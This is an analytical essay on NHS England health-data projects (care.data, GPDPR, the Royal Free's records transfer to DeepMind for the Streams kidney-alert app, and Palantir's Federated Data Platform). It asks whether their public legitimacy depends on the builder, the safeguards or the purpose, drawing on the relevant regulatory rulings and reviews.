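# Does the public legitimacy of data-driven AI projects depend on who builds them?

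## What makes a public data project legitimate, and who counts as its builder?

The National Health Service (NHS) in England holds medical records on almost the whole population, and since 2013 three projects to make more use of them have met serious resistance. The first, care.data, which the government announced in 2013, would have copied records from family doctors into a central database for planning and research. NHS England, the body that runs the service nationally, suspended it within weeks of starting a public information campaign and later closed it. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, passed about 1.6 million patients' records to DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google, to test Streams, an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. In November 2023 NHS England gave a group led by Palantir, an American data-analysis company, a contract worth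 up to £330 million for the Federated Data Platform (FDP), software that connects data held by hospitals and other NHS bodies. The contract will now end in 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that ministers will start a new tender in late 2027 and that two parliamentary committees had called for the contract to end.

Care.data was meant to help plan services better, the Royal Free project to speed up treatment of kidney injury, and the FDP to shorten waiting lists. The three projects had different builders and different legal positions. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) describes care.data as "perfectly lawful", and NHS England cites several statutory powers for the FDP, but the data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by transferring data. A private company led the work in only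 two of the cases, and a regulator found an unlawful transfer in only one, so neither private leadership nor illegality can explain all three.

### Acceptance, trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

A project is accepted when people tolerate or support it, which researchers measure through polls, opt-outs, protest and uptake. A project is legitimate when it is lawful, its sponsors can justify it to the people it affects, and those people have some way to challenge it. Trust is the confidence people place in an organisation, and trustworthiness is whether the organisation deserves it.

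The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gives examples of people trusting someone untrustworthy and distrusting something trustworthy. Professional investors entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff, who stole the money, and some parents refused the MMR vaccine, exposing their children to the greater danger of measles. She adds that polls cannot settle who deserves trust, because they measure attitudes, which can be wrong. In 2007, for example, the pollster Ipsos MORI found that 90% of people in the UK generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Evidence of trustworthiness is harder to get than evidence of attitudes, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

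People can also trust an organisation and still reject what it does. The NHS is among the most trusted institutions in the UK, but Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2023) observe in *Data-driven research and healthcare* that this trust does not seem to extend to its sharing of data with private companies.

People can accept a project that isn't legitimate, and this is easy to overlook because people don't complain about a practice they don't know about. In the survey behind *Operationalizing transparency regarding the use of health data for research*, more than half of the respondents did not know that researchers might use their health data. The Royal Free's patients were in that position. The regulator faulted the trust for not adequately telling them that it would use their data in the test, according to the announcement in Wired-GOV's *Royal Free* (2017). The reverse also happens, as when some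 parents refused the MMR vaccine although the programme was lawful and well justified. Acceptance is therefore only evidence of legitimacy, and it is better evidence when the people concerned know about the project.

### Social licence

A social licence is the informal permission the public gives to a practice. Carter and colleagues took the idea from the sociologist Everett Hughes, who wrote about the licence society grants an occupation to do things others may not, and from business ethics, where "social licence to operate" refers to the expectations a company must meet beyond its legal duties. Writers on business ethics often cite Australian mining, where a firm that obeys the law but loses local approval can expect disputes and costly delay.

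The law may allow less use of data than the public would accept, or more. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences argued that the bodies controlling access to medical records were more cautious than the public wanted, and urged them to be bold. Carter and colleagues think care.data rested on a similar assumption about patients' goodwill, and they doubt the evidence for it. Much of what researchers knew about public support came from people who had agreed to take part in a particular study, often of a condition that concerned them. These participants had met someone asking for their help and could expect some benefit. Their support doesn't show that the public would accept monthly copying of everyone's records for purposes nobody could fully list in advance.

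Carter and colleagues propose three conditions for a social licence: reciprocity, which starts with two-way communication; non-exploitation; and service of the public good. They ask for a process and a result that reasonable citizens could recognise as defensible, even if not everyone agrees. In a briefing, the University of Edinburgh (2021) adds that project leaders have to keep earning the licence and can lose it. Social licence is closer to acceptance than to legitimacy because it concerns what the public actually permits. A well-run project could lose its licence because of a false rumour, even if there was nothing wrong with the project.

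### Sponsor, builder and host

"Who builds it?" can refer to at least three parties. The sponsor is the public body that commissions a system, the builder designs and supplies it, and the host operates the machines it runs on.

| Project | Sponsor | Builder | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| care.data | NHS England | Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), a public body, with commercially supplied extraction software | HSCIC |
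| Streams | Royal Free hospital trust | DeepMind | Outside the trust: DeepMind received and processed the records |
| Federated Data Platform | NHS England | Palantir-led group, with IQVIA supplying the privacy software | Amazon Web Services, in a UK data centre |

care.data comes nearest to a project that the NHS built for itself. *Opting out of care.data* names NHS England and HSCIC as its leaders, and the law that Parliament passed in 2012 gave HSCIC the task of collecting, holding and analysing the data, as *Care.data and access to UK health records* explains. Even so, the tool that would have pulled records out of doctors' systems ran on a commercial supplier's software. At the Royal Free, the trust signed its agreement with Google UK Limited, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, so the parent company was in the deal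 from its first day.

The FDP has the longest chain. NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes a consortium under Palantir that also includes the consultancies Accenture, PwC and Carnall Farrar, and NECS, an NHS support unit. Slides from the Strategy Unit (2025), an NHS analysis team, show Palantir's Foundry software running on Amazon's machines. A hospital therefore reaches its data through two American companies. The objections that Stan lists concern only Palantir. Critics dislike its founders' views and fear vendor lock-in, meaning that the NHS could not change supplier without great cost or loss of function. If critics objected only to an American company holding the data, they should object to Amazon just as much.

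### The legal roles and who polices them

UK data protection law assigns duties according to who makes the decisions. A data controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a data processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* quotes a letter in which Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, told the Royal Free that it was the controller and DeepMind the processor, so her ruling was against the hospital. Palantir also says that it acts only as a processor, according to Think Digital Partners' *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns* (2026).

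The FDP is a set of separate platforms, called instances. Each hospital trust or local care board is the controller of the data in its own instance, and NHS England is the controller of the national one, as NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform infrastructure* sets out. NHS England also shares control of the local instances' design and governance. A controller must choose processors that can guarantee compliance, but the main legal burden stays with the public sponsor. The public often distrusts the builder instead, and much of the argument over these projects comes from that mismatch.

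NHS England's *Overarching data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the Federated Data Platform (FDP)* defines most of the other terms. Identifiable data is linked to a named person. De-identified data has had names, NHS numbers and similar details removed or replaced. If a consistent code replaces them, the data is pseudonymised. Analysts can still link one patient's records across datasets, and whoever holds the key can reverse the process, so the law still treats pseudonymised data as personal. Properly anonymised data is not personal data, though rare diseases and small numbers can make people identifiable.

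Purpose matters as much as form. Direct care covers preventing, investigating and treating illness in individuals, along with local quality checks by their care team. Secondary use means everything else, chiefly planning and research. The distinction matters mainly because of the common-law duty of confidentiality, which judges developed separately from data protection statutes, so a project can comply with those statutes and still breach confidence. The duty arises when a patient tells a clinician something and can reasonably expect the clinician to keep it private. For direct care, the law treats the patient's consent as implied. For secondary use, an organisation needs another route, such as explicit consent, a legal direction to collect the data, or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. An independent Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on these approvals.

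The national data opt-out lets patients in England refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. A separate "type 1" opt-out, which patients register with their family doctor, stops information leaving the practice except for their own care. Neither lets a patient opt out of the FDP as a whole. At launch, NHS England judged that neither opt-out applied to any of the platform's tools, because the local tools that used confidential information did so for direct care, and the national tools held no confidential information that the opt-outs covered. A person who opts out because of Palantir is therefore mostly withdrawing their data from research and planning outside the FDP.

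In a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a controller states what data a system uses, who can see it and how the controller limits the risks. The law requires one where processing is likely to put people at high risk. The controller writes it about its own project, so its value depends on its accuracy. In its June 2026 *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, NHS England conceded that the DPIA for one part of the FDP had mentioned only NHS England staff as having access to identifiable data there, when some suppliers' engineers had access too.

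Two officials oversee this system. The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law and can investigate, order changes and impose fines. Denham asked the Royal Free to sign an undertaking to change its practices but did not fine it, and she let Streams continue meanwhile. The Commissioner has no authority to decide whether a lawful project is one the public wants.

The National Data Guardian, currently Nicola Byrne, comes closer to addressing that question but has weaker powers. Under a 2018 Act she can publish guidance that health bodies must take into account, but she cannot fine anyone or halt a project. Her influence depends on people telling her the truth and listening to her. Digital Health's *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access* (2026) reports that she had not known external staff could see patient information on the FDP. After she asked, NHS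 England corrected the assessment and began reviewing suppliers' permissions.

### How far these are AI projects

All three projects are primarily data systems, and care.data was a database. The IAPP headline *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* mentions AI because DeepMind was an AI company, although Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood-test results. The FDP has the strongest connection to AI, since Strategy Unit slides list building and deploying models among the uses of Foundry.

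AI developers also depend on such systems for data, as when they train medical models on routine patient records. According to research reviewed in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, when trust is low, fewer people take part, those who do are less representative of the population, and the resulting models are weaker.

### Three rival answers

There are three competing explanations for why people accept or reject projects like these, and they may not all explain the same thing. For instance, a supplier's identity could affect whether people accept a project, while the project's legitimacy depends on something else.

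One view is that a project's legitimacy depends on who builds it. James Frith, the minister for health innovation, gave this view official backing in August 2026, when he wrote to MPs that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share data. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* reports his figure of about 60,000 new opt-outs in four months, roughly 0.1% of England's population. Campaigners had predicted far more. Foxglove's *The NHS Federated Data Platform and Palantir* (2023) cites a YouGov poll in which 48% of adults who had not opted out said they were likely to do so if a private company ran the platform, though the poll measured stated intentions and asked about private companies in general. If legitimacy does depend on the builder, a different supplier working under identical rules should calm the opposition. care.data is a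 difficult case for this view because a public body ran it.

Others hold that a project's legitimacy depends on its safeguards. The Goldacre Review, which the government commissioned after care.data and published in 2022, recommended trusted research environments: secure systems in which researchers analyse records without taking copies away. LMC's *Goldacre review of patient data use for research* summarises the reasoning that a system able to block and detect misuse, and to publish a log of every action, will earn public trust. Fitzsimmons (2022), in *Why trusted research environments are not about trust*, points out that several research programmes, including Genomics England, already worked this way. Supporters disagree about what such environments achieve. Graham and colleagues argued that they reduce or remove the need for trust. Affleck, Westaway and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted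 research environments are definitely about trust*, replied that this is a fundamental mistake, although the environments do remove some risks. If legitimacy depends on safeguards, a builder the public had rejected should win acceptance once the controls are tight enough.

The remaining answer is that legitimacy depends on what the data is for, whether people had a real choice, and whether the sponsor told them the truth. Aitken, de St. Jorre and colleagues (2016), in *Public responses to the sharing and linkage of health data*, reviewed 25 qualitative studies and found wide support for research use where people saw a public benefit and trusted those conducting or overseeing the work. In the National Data Guardian's *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023), Byrne draws six conditions from the research on commercial involvement. Authentic communication and transparency come first, and she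 says that their importance "cannot be emphasised enough". The others are a clear reason for involving a company, proof that the company is trustworthy, a demonstrable public benefit, a public benefit larger than the commercial one, and adequate safeguards. Her list therefore also covers the builder and the safeguards, but most of the studies behind it concerned companies that wanted data for research, whereas Palantir supplies software. Her ordering also does not address the possibility that a sponsor is entirely open about its choice of supplier and people object because they understand it.

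## Why did care.data fail when the NHS itself was running it?

By 2013 the NHS already had a national store of coded hospital records, called Hospital Episode Statistics. NHS England wanted to use care.data to add records from general practice. Each month, a central service would have copied data on most routine GP consultations and passed it to HSCIC, the public body that held the hospital records.

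The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave HSCIC the power to obtain identifiable information from practices, and practices' NHS contracts obliged them to supply it unless a patient objected, so NHS England did not have to ask anyone for consent. According to Carter and colleagues, the Department of Health also amended the NHS Constitution, which sets out patients' rights, that year to say that patients were expected to share their information for planning and research.

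NHS England gave care.data six aims. Five concerned the health service itself: patient choice, customer service, transparency, better outcomes and accountability. The sixth was economic growth, which NHS England hoped to encourage by making England the world's default location for health services research.

### What the safeguards left open

Most of the safeguards applied after HSCIC had collected the data. According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, users would normally receive anonymised data, and anyone who needed identifiable records without patients' consent would have to go through the Confidentiality Advisory Group. HSCIC had its own Data Access Advisory Group to review applications. Recipients of pseudonymised or identifiable data would sign an agreement not to pass it on or try to re-identify patients.

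It was much less clear who could apply for the data, and for what purposes. The 2012 Act allowed HSCIC to share patient information with organisations outside the NHS and medical research. *Care.data and access to UK health records* criticised the unclear criteria for access and the weak protection of anonymity. Once a recipient had its own copy of the data, HSCIC depended on that recipient to keep its promises.

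Patients could object in two ways, both through their GP. Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, promised the type 1 objection in 2013. A type 2 objection, the forerunner of today's national data opt-out, would stop HSCIC from passing on identifiable information it had received from any source, including hospitals.

### The leaflet and the pause

In January 2014 NHS England sent 26.5 million households a leaflet titled *Better Information Means Better Care*. The leaflet was not addressed to named patients, so people could easily take it for junk mail. It mentioned care.data only in a pointer to a website. It described the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although HSCIC had acknowledged a small risk that someone could re-identify patients with rare diseases. The leaflet contained no opt-out form, and GPs got no extra money or staff to discuss the scheme with patients who wanted to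 object.

When the Guardian reported that patient data would be for sale, Geraint Lewis, NHS England's chief data officer, promised that nobody would get data for selling or administering insurance. Most of the public comments below NHS England's *Response to Guardian story “NHS patient data to be made available for sale”* (2014) are hostile. The commenters are not a representative sample of the public, but some asked good questions. One reader asked how the NHS would check that recipients kept to their contracts, and who would investigate if they didn't. A researcher who saw the scheme's advantages wasn't surprised that people were irritated to learn of it from a newspaper.

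NHS England paused care.data on 18 February 2014 after criticism from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the British Medical Association (BMA) and the patients' body Healthwatch England. NHS England (2014) moved the start of collection from April to the autumn and planned to test data quality with a few volunteer practices. Tim Kelsey, its director for patients and information, said that patients needed more time to learn about the benefits and their right to object. Healthwatch and the RCGP both welcomed the delay as a chance to inform people properly, and neither asked for a different organisation to run the scheme.

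### Where hospital records had already gone

About a week after the pause, the Telegraph reported that HSCIC's predecessor, the NHS Information Centre, had sold hospital data covering 47 million patients over 13 years to an actuarial society, to help insurers refine their premiums. HSCIC said its predecessor should have looked harder at the request, according to National Health Executive's *Lack of ‘scrutiny’ allowed patient data to be sold to insurers* (2014). HSCIC also said that the data did not include full postcodes or dates of birth and that nobody had used it to analyse individual premiums. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2014), whose members did the research, rejected the claim that the NHS had sold data to insurers. It said it was a non-profit professional body that had used anonymised records to study critical illness, and that it had published its analysis but had not passed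 on the records. But it also said the analysis was meant to help actuaries price critical illness cover more accurately, which was close to what many patients feared.

Then it emerged that the consultancy PA Consulting had bought hospital data and uploaded it to Google's cloud storage, because searches on its own servers took too long. HSCIC confirmed that its predecessor had signed the agreement in 2011. It had obtained written confirmation that no Google staff could see the data. But Kelsey had just assured MPs that care.data information would not go to the United States, and Digital Health thought it extremely likely that Google had held the hospital data outside the UK and EU. The health minister Jane Ellison also had to apologise to Parliament for telling MPs that the actuaries had received only publicly available, non-identifiable totals. They had in fact received pseudonymised records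 that someone could have re-identified.

HSCIC's board asked one of its non-executive directors, Sir Nick Partridge, to review all the data its predecessor had released, with the accountancy firm PwC doing the detailed work. *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) counted 3,059 releases of potentially identifiable data between April 2005 and March 2013. Universities received 879 of them, the Department of Health and the wider NHS 827, and private companies 588. In two cases, nobody could establish from the records who had received the data.

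A private contractor, Northgate, managed the release of hospital statistics until 2009. PwC found a data agreement for every Northgate release it sampled, but no evidence that Northgate had obtained the Information Centre's permission or that the right committee had approved any of them. Partridge could not tell whether Northgate had skipped the approvals or only failed to keep the paperwork, and he blamed the Information Centre for managing the contract too loosely. Records improved after the Centre took the work back, but about 10% of the later sample still lacked proof of full compliance. Nine medical research programmes had been receiving official death records without the required legal clearance, and HSCIC suspended them.

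Partridge also found that three reinsurance companies still had agreements allowing them to use hospital data until 2015 or 2016, so the agreements were in force when Lewis made his promise about insurance. HSCIC itself had sent the companies no data, and its chief executive asked them to delete what they held. The Care Act 2014 later limited such releases to purposes that benefit health and social care.

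Public bodies also used NHS information in ways that patients might not have expected. Between 2008 and 2013, law enforcement agencies made 28,744 requests to trace people through the central NHS register, and the NHS completed at least 10,647 traces. Most of the successful traces were for the UK Border Agency. The agencies received no clinical information. They usually learned only the health area where the person had last registered with a GP.

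Partridge found no malfeasance and no attempt to evade the Data Protection Act, and nobody had ever complained of a breach of confidence. The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, since few patients knew about the releases. PwC said the failings were not systemic. In *Patching HSCIC's holes* (2014), the privacy campaign group medConfidential argued that the same findings showed systemic failings, because the sample contained several kinds of procedural breach and the releases spanned eight years. Partridge's conclusion is closer to medConfidential's. He found that the Information Centre had lacked the checks needed to ensure proper approval, and that it was unclear whether every release had served an appropriate purpose. He recommended a single release process, audits of recipients, a public register of releases, and a technical way for outsiders to use data without taking it away.

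### The objections that HSCIC did not carry out

HSCIC could reasonably attribute these failures to its predecessor, although it had inherited many of the staff and procedures. But HSCIC itself failed to act on type 2 objections, which patients had been registering with their GPs since the leaflet arrived. For more than two years, it continued to share the records of about 700,000 objectors for research and other purposes beyond their care.

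HSCIC's board papers, *Health and Social Care Information Centre Board* (2016), reprint the formal undertaking it signed in April 2016, which sets out the Information Commissioner's findings. For legal and technical reasons, HSCIC had been unable to collect, record or apply the objections. Hunt removed the legal obstacle with a formal direction that month. The Commissioner accepted that HSCIC had legitimate grounds for sharing the data, but found that it had broken data protection law by treating people unfairly, since anyone who had opted out would expect the opt-out to work. He also criticised HSCIC for telling the public only through a notice on its website.

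The undertaking gave HSCIC six months to build a working system and make the affected patients aware. HSCIC also had to contact everyone who had received the data and ask them to destroy it and take a corrected copy where possible. Hunt's direction exempted several uses from type 2 objections, including the national cancer registry, official statistics and cases of overriding public interest. Some objections still could not take effect because HSCIC needed GPs to send it the patients' NHS numbers, and as of late April, 26 practices had refused and another 159 had not yet agreed. According to Digital Health's *NHS Digital will not face "regulatory action" from ICO* (2017), HSCIC said two days after the deadline that it was complying, and the regulator later accepted that it had a system in place.

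NHS England closed care.data on 6 July 2016, when the scheme had been paused for more than two years. That day the government published the National Data Guardian's *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016), in which Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the Guardian, proposed a simpler opt-out covering all uses beyond a patient's own care. According to the ministerial statement in the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, care.data closed because her proposal went further than the scheme's planned approach.

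### Testing the social licence diagnosis

Carter and colleagues argue that care.data had legal authority but lacked a social licence, and they identify three defects.

One defect was in what they call warrants of trust. In their view, people seldom decide whether to support research by studying how researchers govern it, and instead look for signs that the institution is legitimate and will not harm them, exploit them or make them look gullible. Consent forms and information sheets matter partly as "symbolic tokens" of a trustworthy process, even when nobody reads them closely. Low awareness alone might therefore have done little damage to care.data. But the impersonal leaflet, the missing form and the lack of any real chance to influence the policy all suggested that NHS England had not taken patients seriously. These were faults in the process, and a private company could have made the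 same mistakes.

Carter and colleagues also say that care.data broke with what patients expect of their GP. People tell GPs things in confidence, and under care.data GPs would have lost control of that information every month. Some patients might then have confided less. Of the three defects, this comes closest to an objection to the builder, because it concerns which organisation holds the records. But the choice was between two parts of the NHS, and patients did not necessarily trust both equally. HSCIC did not have "NHS" in its name, and Caldicott later recommended that it use its change of name to NHS Digital to show the public that it belonged to the NHS "family". Someone who thinks legitimacy depends on the builder could therefore argue that care.data had the wrong one, a distant agency that patients did not recognise as the NHS they trusted.

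The remaining defect was doubt about whether care.data served the public good. Patients used to a public service may not have expected economic growth to be a reason for sharing their records, and Carter and colleagues think many would have suspected that companies would profit. They also point out that the NHS is now a collection of legally separate bodies and private contractors, so even a transfer "within the NHS" may send data to a company. These objections concern the purpose of the sharing and the recipients of the data, such as the actuaries and PA Consulting, who are separate from the sponsor, the builder and the host. People can therefore fear commercial use when a public body holds the data, as they do when a private company builds the project.

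Carter and colleagues' diagnosis is limited because they did not survey people who objected to care.data. They relied largely on earlier studies of research volunteers, despite their own doubts about such evidence. Their favourable example is a Scottish programme that used public engagement to decide how to govern linked health data. That programme judged each proposal by its risks, but a monthly copy of every patient's GP record is a much larger request, so the comparison can't show how much the engagement contributed.

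They also published in January 2015, before the regulator ruled on the ignored objections. They mostly explain why care.data looked untrustworthy, while Partridge and the Commissioner found that the organisations handling the data had in some respects been untrustworthy. Better communication would not have fixed that. If NHS England had sent patients a personal letter with a form attached, more of them would probably have registered type 2 objections that HSCIC could not carry out.

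Caldicott's review provides some direct evidence of the public's priorities, from eight focus groups, an online survey of more than 400 patients and service users, and earlier research. People trusted the public sector, and the NHS in particular, more than profit-making organisations. Their views on uses of their data beyond their own care depended on the purpose, and marketing and insurance worried them most. Caldicott concluded that dividing organisations into NHS and non-NHS without regard to purpose "can be artificial and misleading", and based her opt-out on purpose. But her team had not explored private companies' role in NHS work in depth with the focus groups, so there is limited evidence that purpose mattered more to people than the organisation.

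She also described the Leeds Care Record, which let health professionals in the city see information about patients they were treating. Local organisers told patients about it through leaflets and posters in GP practices, press coverage and events. After more than 18 months, 67 of 760,000 patients had opted out. Patients had an obvious reason to accept a system that helped their own doctors, and some may not have known about it. Still, the low number of opt-outs suggests that people did not object to electronic record sharing by the NHS as such.

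### The second attempt, in 2021

In 2021 HSCIC, by then called NHS Digital, tried again with General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR). It planned to collect coded GP records, including sex, ethnicity and sexual orientation, from 1 July. The companies that supply GPs' computer systems would pseudonymise the data before sending it, but NHS Digital could sometimes reverse this if it had a legal reason.

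Much of the design was familiar from care.data. Practices had a legal duty to supply the data, and patients had to opt out by filling in a type 1 form and handing it to their GP. According to *Is enough being done to inform patients about plans to use data*, NHS Digital first set a deadline of 23 June for this. Anyone who objected after collection began could stop further copying but could not withdraw what NHS Digital already had. According to a GP practice notice on Practice365, the national data opt-out would not prevent the collection and would apply only when NHS Digital shared the data, so patients who had registered one might have wrongly thought they were covered.

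Doctors' organisations again led the opposition. On 8 June NHS Digital postponed the start to 1 September. In a joint letter the following month, *General Practice Data for Planning and Research* (2021), the BMA and RCGP attributed the delay to their lobbying and called it the minimum the profession had asked for.

On 19 July the government dropped the September date as well. Jo Churchill, the minister for primary care, told every GP in England by letter that collection would begin only when four conditions were met. *GP Data for Planning and Research* (Churchill, 2021) required NHS Digital to clear the backlog of opt-outs, be able to delete a patient's data if they opted out later, run a campaign to make patients aware of the scheme, and build a trusted research environment, which the Goldacre Review also recommended the following year. Churchill named OpenSAFELY, an existing system of this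 kind, as one of the models. She also promised to publish who had run which query, and gave the BMA, the RCGP and the National Data Guardian oversight of the arrangements before any upload.

Some of these changes addressed problems that dated from care.data. Partridge had recommended in 2014 that HSCIC find a way to give outsiders access without releasing data to them, and in 2021 ministers made this a condition of going ahead. Nicola Byrne, by then the National Data Guardian, welcomed the delay and hoped for "no more surprises". Churchill did not set a new start date. In August 2023 Byrne listed GPDPR alongside care.data among the NHS's "history lessons". She blamed poor communication, which she thought had left room for speculation and misinformation. Some patients had opted out to show their distrust of the programme.

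No private company built either scheme, and both sponsors were part of the NHS, one of the most trusted institutions in the country. That trust was not enough to win acceptance for either scheme. It may still have helped, but nobody has tried the same data collection under a private builder, so we can't compare. We also can't tell from these two schemes whether tighter safeguards or better treatment of patients would have been enough. Churchill's conditions combined the two, so even a successful launch would not have shown which had persuaded people.

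## What went wrong when the Royal Free gave DeepMind 1.6 million patient records?

The Royal Free's project with DeepMind began while NHS England was still trying to revive care.data. In July 2015 the trust's clinicians approached the company about software to help them treat acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to dialysis or death.

Between 13% and 18% of people admitted to hospital have acute kidney injury, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), a group of outsiders whom DeepMind invited to scrutinise its health work. The condition causes few early symptoms, so doctors depend on blood tests that show a rise in creatinine, a waste product from muscles that healthy kidneys clear quickly. Busy staff might not learn that a result was back for hours or even days. DeepMind's Streams app checked results automatically and sent an alert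 to a clinician's phone, along with the patient's earlier results and medical history.

Streams sent alerts based on an algorithm that NHS England had told hospitals to adopt in June 2014. A working group of kidney specialists and biochemists had standardised it, and it involved no machine learning. DeepMind acknowledged that the algorithm could miss cases and flag patients who did not have the condition.

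### What the trust agreed to send

On 29 September 2015 the trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement with Google UK. *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024), the Court of Appeal judgment on a later claim on behalf of the patients, describes how the transfer worked. The hospital's systems generated an electronic message for each event during a visit, such as an admission, a test order, a result or a discharge. Some messages contained notes that staff had typed. DeepMind received five years of these records in October 2015, followed by a live feed of new ones. The records identified the patients and included people whose GPs had sent blood samples to the trust's laboratories, some of whom may never have visited its hospitals.

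The agreement covered much more than kidney alerts, as Powles and Hodson pointed out in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017). Julia Powles was a researcher in law and computing at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson was the journalist who had first revealed the agreement. The agreement allowed DeepMind to build tools for detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It also described a platform called Patient Rescue, which would provide data analysis to NHS hospitals as a service. It did not specifically rule out using AI on the records.

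DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without saying how many records it held. Patients could first learn the number on 29 April, when New Scientist published Hodson's investigation, seven months after the trust signed the agreement. In May the trust pointed out that patients could opt out.

### Why an app without AI became an AI story

Royal Free London was right that Streams did not use artificial intelligence. Its *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement during testing phase Streams app* also said that the records had not been used for AI research or shared with Google's services, products or advertising.

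DeepMind and the trust did have plans for AI. In October 2015 Google and DeepMind applied for research ethics approval for a project that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury and other deterioration. They received approval the next month but did not pursue the project. In January 2016 DeepMind and the trust signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding about a much wider partnership. Its proposals included predicting patients' risk of death or readmission and managing beds. DeepMind wanted data for machine learning research, and the trust hoped for "reputational gain" from working with such a prominent company. The public learned of the memorandum only in June 2016, after a freedom of information request.

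Suspicion of DeepMind was therefore reasonable, even though Streams was a simple app. When a contract leaves open how data may be used, people guess from the builder's business. An ordinary hospital software firm could have signed the same agreement and created the same legal problems, but few people would have wondered whether it planned to train AI models on the records.

### Whether testing counted as direct care

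The trust had not asked patients for consent or sought section 251 approval to share their records without it. It relied on implied consent for direct care, on the basis that clinicians would eventually use Streams to treat patients.

Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, disagreed. In October 2016 she explained why in a letter to the medicines and devices regulator (*NDG Letter to MHRA*, 2016). The trust had told her it had tested a prototype only on a small scale, so no clinician had yet used Streams to care for anyone. She also thought the trust had made too little effort to tell patients about the sharing or let them object.

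In December 2016 the National Data Guardian told the trust that developing new technology is not direct care, even if doctors will later use it to treat people. She wrote in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that implied consent also has to match patients' reasonable expectations, and that she did not believe it had in this case.

The trust's medical director, Powis (2016), replied that DeepMind had used patient data only to test Streams before launch, not to develop it. The court's account supports him on this point, since DeepMind had built the app with made-up data. But this did not change Caldicott's mind. In February 2017 she told him that the trust had transferred the records to test Streams, not to provide direct care, according to ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*.

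The trust argued that no responsible hospital would launch an untested system, and that NHS bodies routinely check new systems with real data. Caldicott agreed that safety testing was important and that organisations needed better guidance. But the need for testing doesn't explain why DeepMind received so many records or why patients weren't told. Google later gave evidence that the tests had involved the data of only 200 to 300 patients. If so, DeepMind held the records of more than 5,000 times as many people as it used in the tests. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), however, had described DeepMind as processing all 1.6 million patients' data for testing, and the Court of Appeal did not decide which account was right.

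Denham, the Information Commissioner, ruled against the trust on 3 July 2017. She agreed with Caldicott that the testing was not direct care. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports that the trust breached at least four of the Data Protection Act's principles. The trust had not informed patients adequately, nor had it pseudonymised the records before sending them. Denham also considered the number of records excessive, according to Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017).

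The trust had to establish a legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how those trials would respect its duty of confidence, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit. SecurityWeek noted that Denham could have fined the trust up to £500,000, but A&O Shearman doubted that the failures met the legal test for a fine, which required that they be likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Denham placed no requirements on DeepMind because the trust was the data controller.

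A&O Shearman also thought DeepMind's role was largely a distraction, since most of the faults would have been the same if the trust had built the app. That is a fair reading of Denham's findings, because a hospital that tests its own software on identifiable records also needs a legal basis and has to inform patients. However, a hospital working alone would have had no reason to give a company five years of records, or to agree to let it build other products with them.

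The audit reopened the argument about direct care. In May 2018 solicitors hired by the trust concluded that testing Streams could be part of direct care, and that the trust had therefore not breached its duty of confidence. Caldicott told the ICO that she disagreed.

### Powles and Hodson's criticisms and DeepMind's reply

Powles and Hodson published their article in March 2017, before Denham's ruling. They saw no reason to doubt that DeepMind meant its promises, but thought the promises had little legal backing.

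Powles and Hodson objected mainly to the number of patients involved. The trust said that acute kidney injury affected more than one in six inpatients, so perhaps five-sixths of the people in the records would never need Streams. Some had left the hospital years earlier, and others had died. They argued that if the chance of future kidney injury justified holding all these records, it would also justify giving DeepMind the records of every NHS patient. They suggested that Streams could instead retrieve a patient's history once that patient had the relevant blood test.

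DeepMind's clinicians sent the journal a long reply, reprinted in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018), alleging 37 factual errors and unsupported statements. They argued that a hospital cannot predict who will return or develop kidney injury. A healthy 25-year-old with appendicitis might develop it, and so do about a quarter of elderly people with a hip fracture. Hospitals and GPs already use commercial software that stores the histories of all their patients, ill or not. They said that retrieving records only after a blood test would not be clinically safe, and that the Royal Free's own kidney consultants had asked for five years of data on everyone.

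This is a good argument for giving a working alert system access to patients' histories. But Streams did not go live until February 2017, more than a year after the trust sent the records. Caldicott and Denham examined the period before the launch, when nobody was receiving care through the app.

They also disagreed about who controlled the data. Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind's freedom to decide how to organise and process the records arguably made it a joint data controller, with legal duties of its own. They objected that the agreement did not expressly forbid linking the records to Google's other data. DeepMind replied that it could act only on the trust's instructions, that the records could not leave the European Economic Area, and that the trust had the right to inspect its premises. In its view, a contract that allows only what the controller instructs is stricter than one that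 tries to list every forbidden use.

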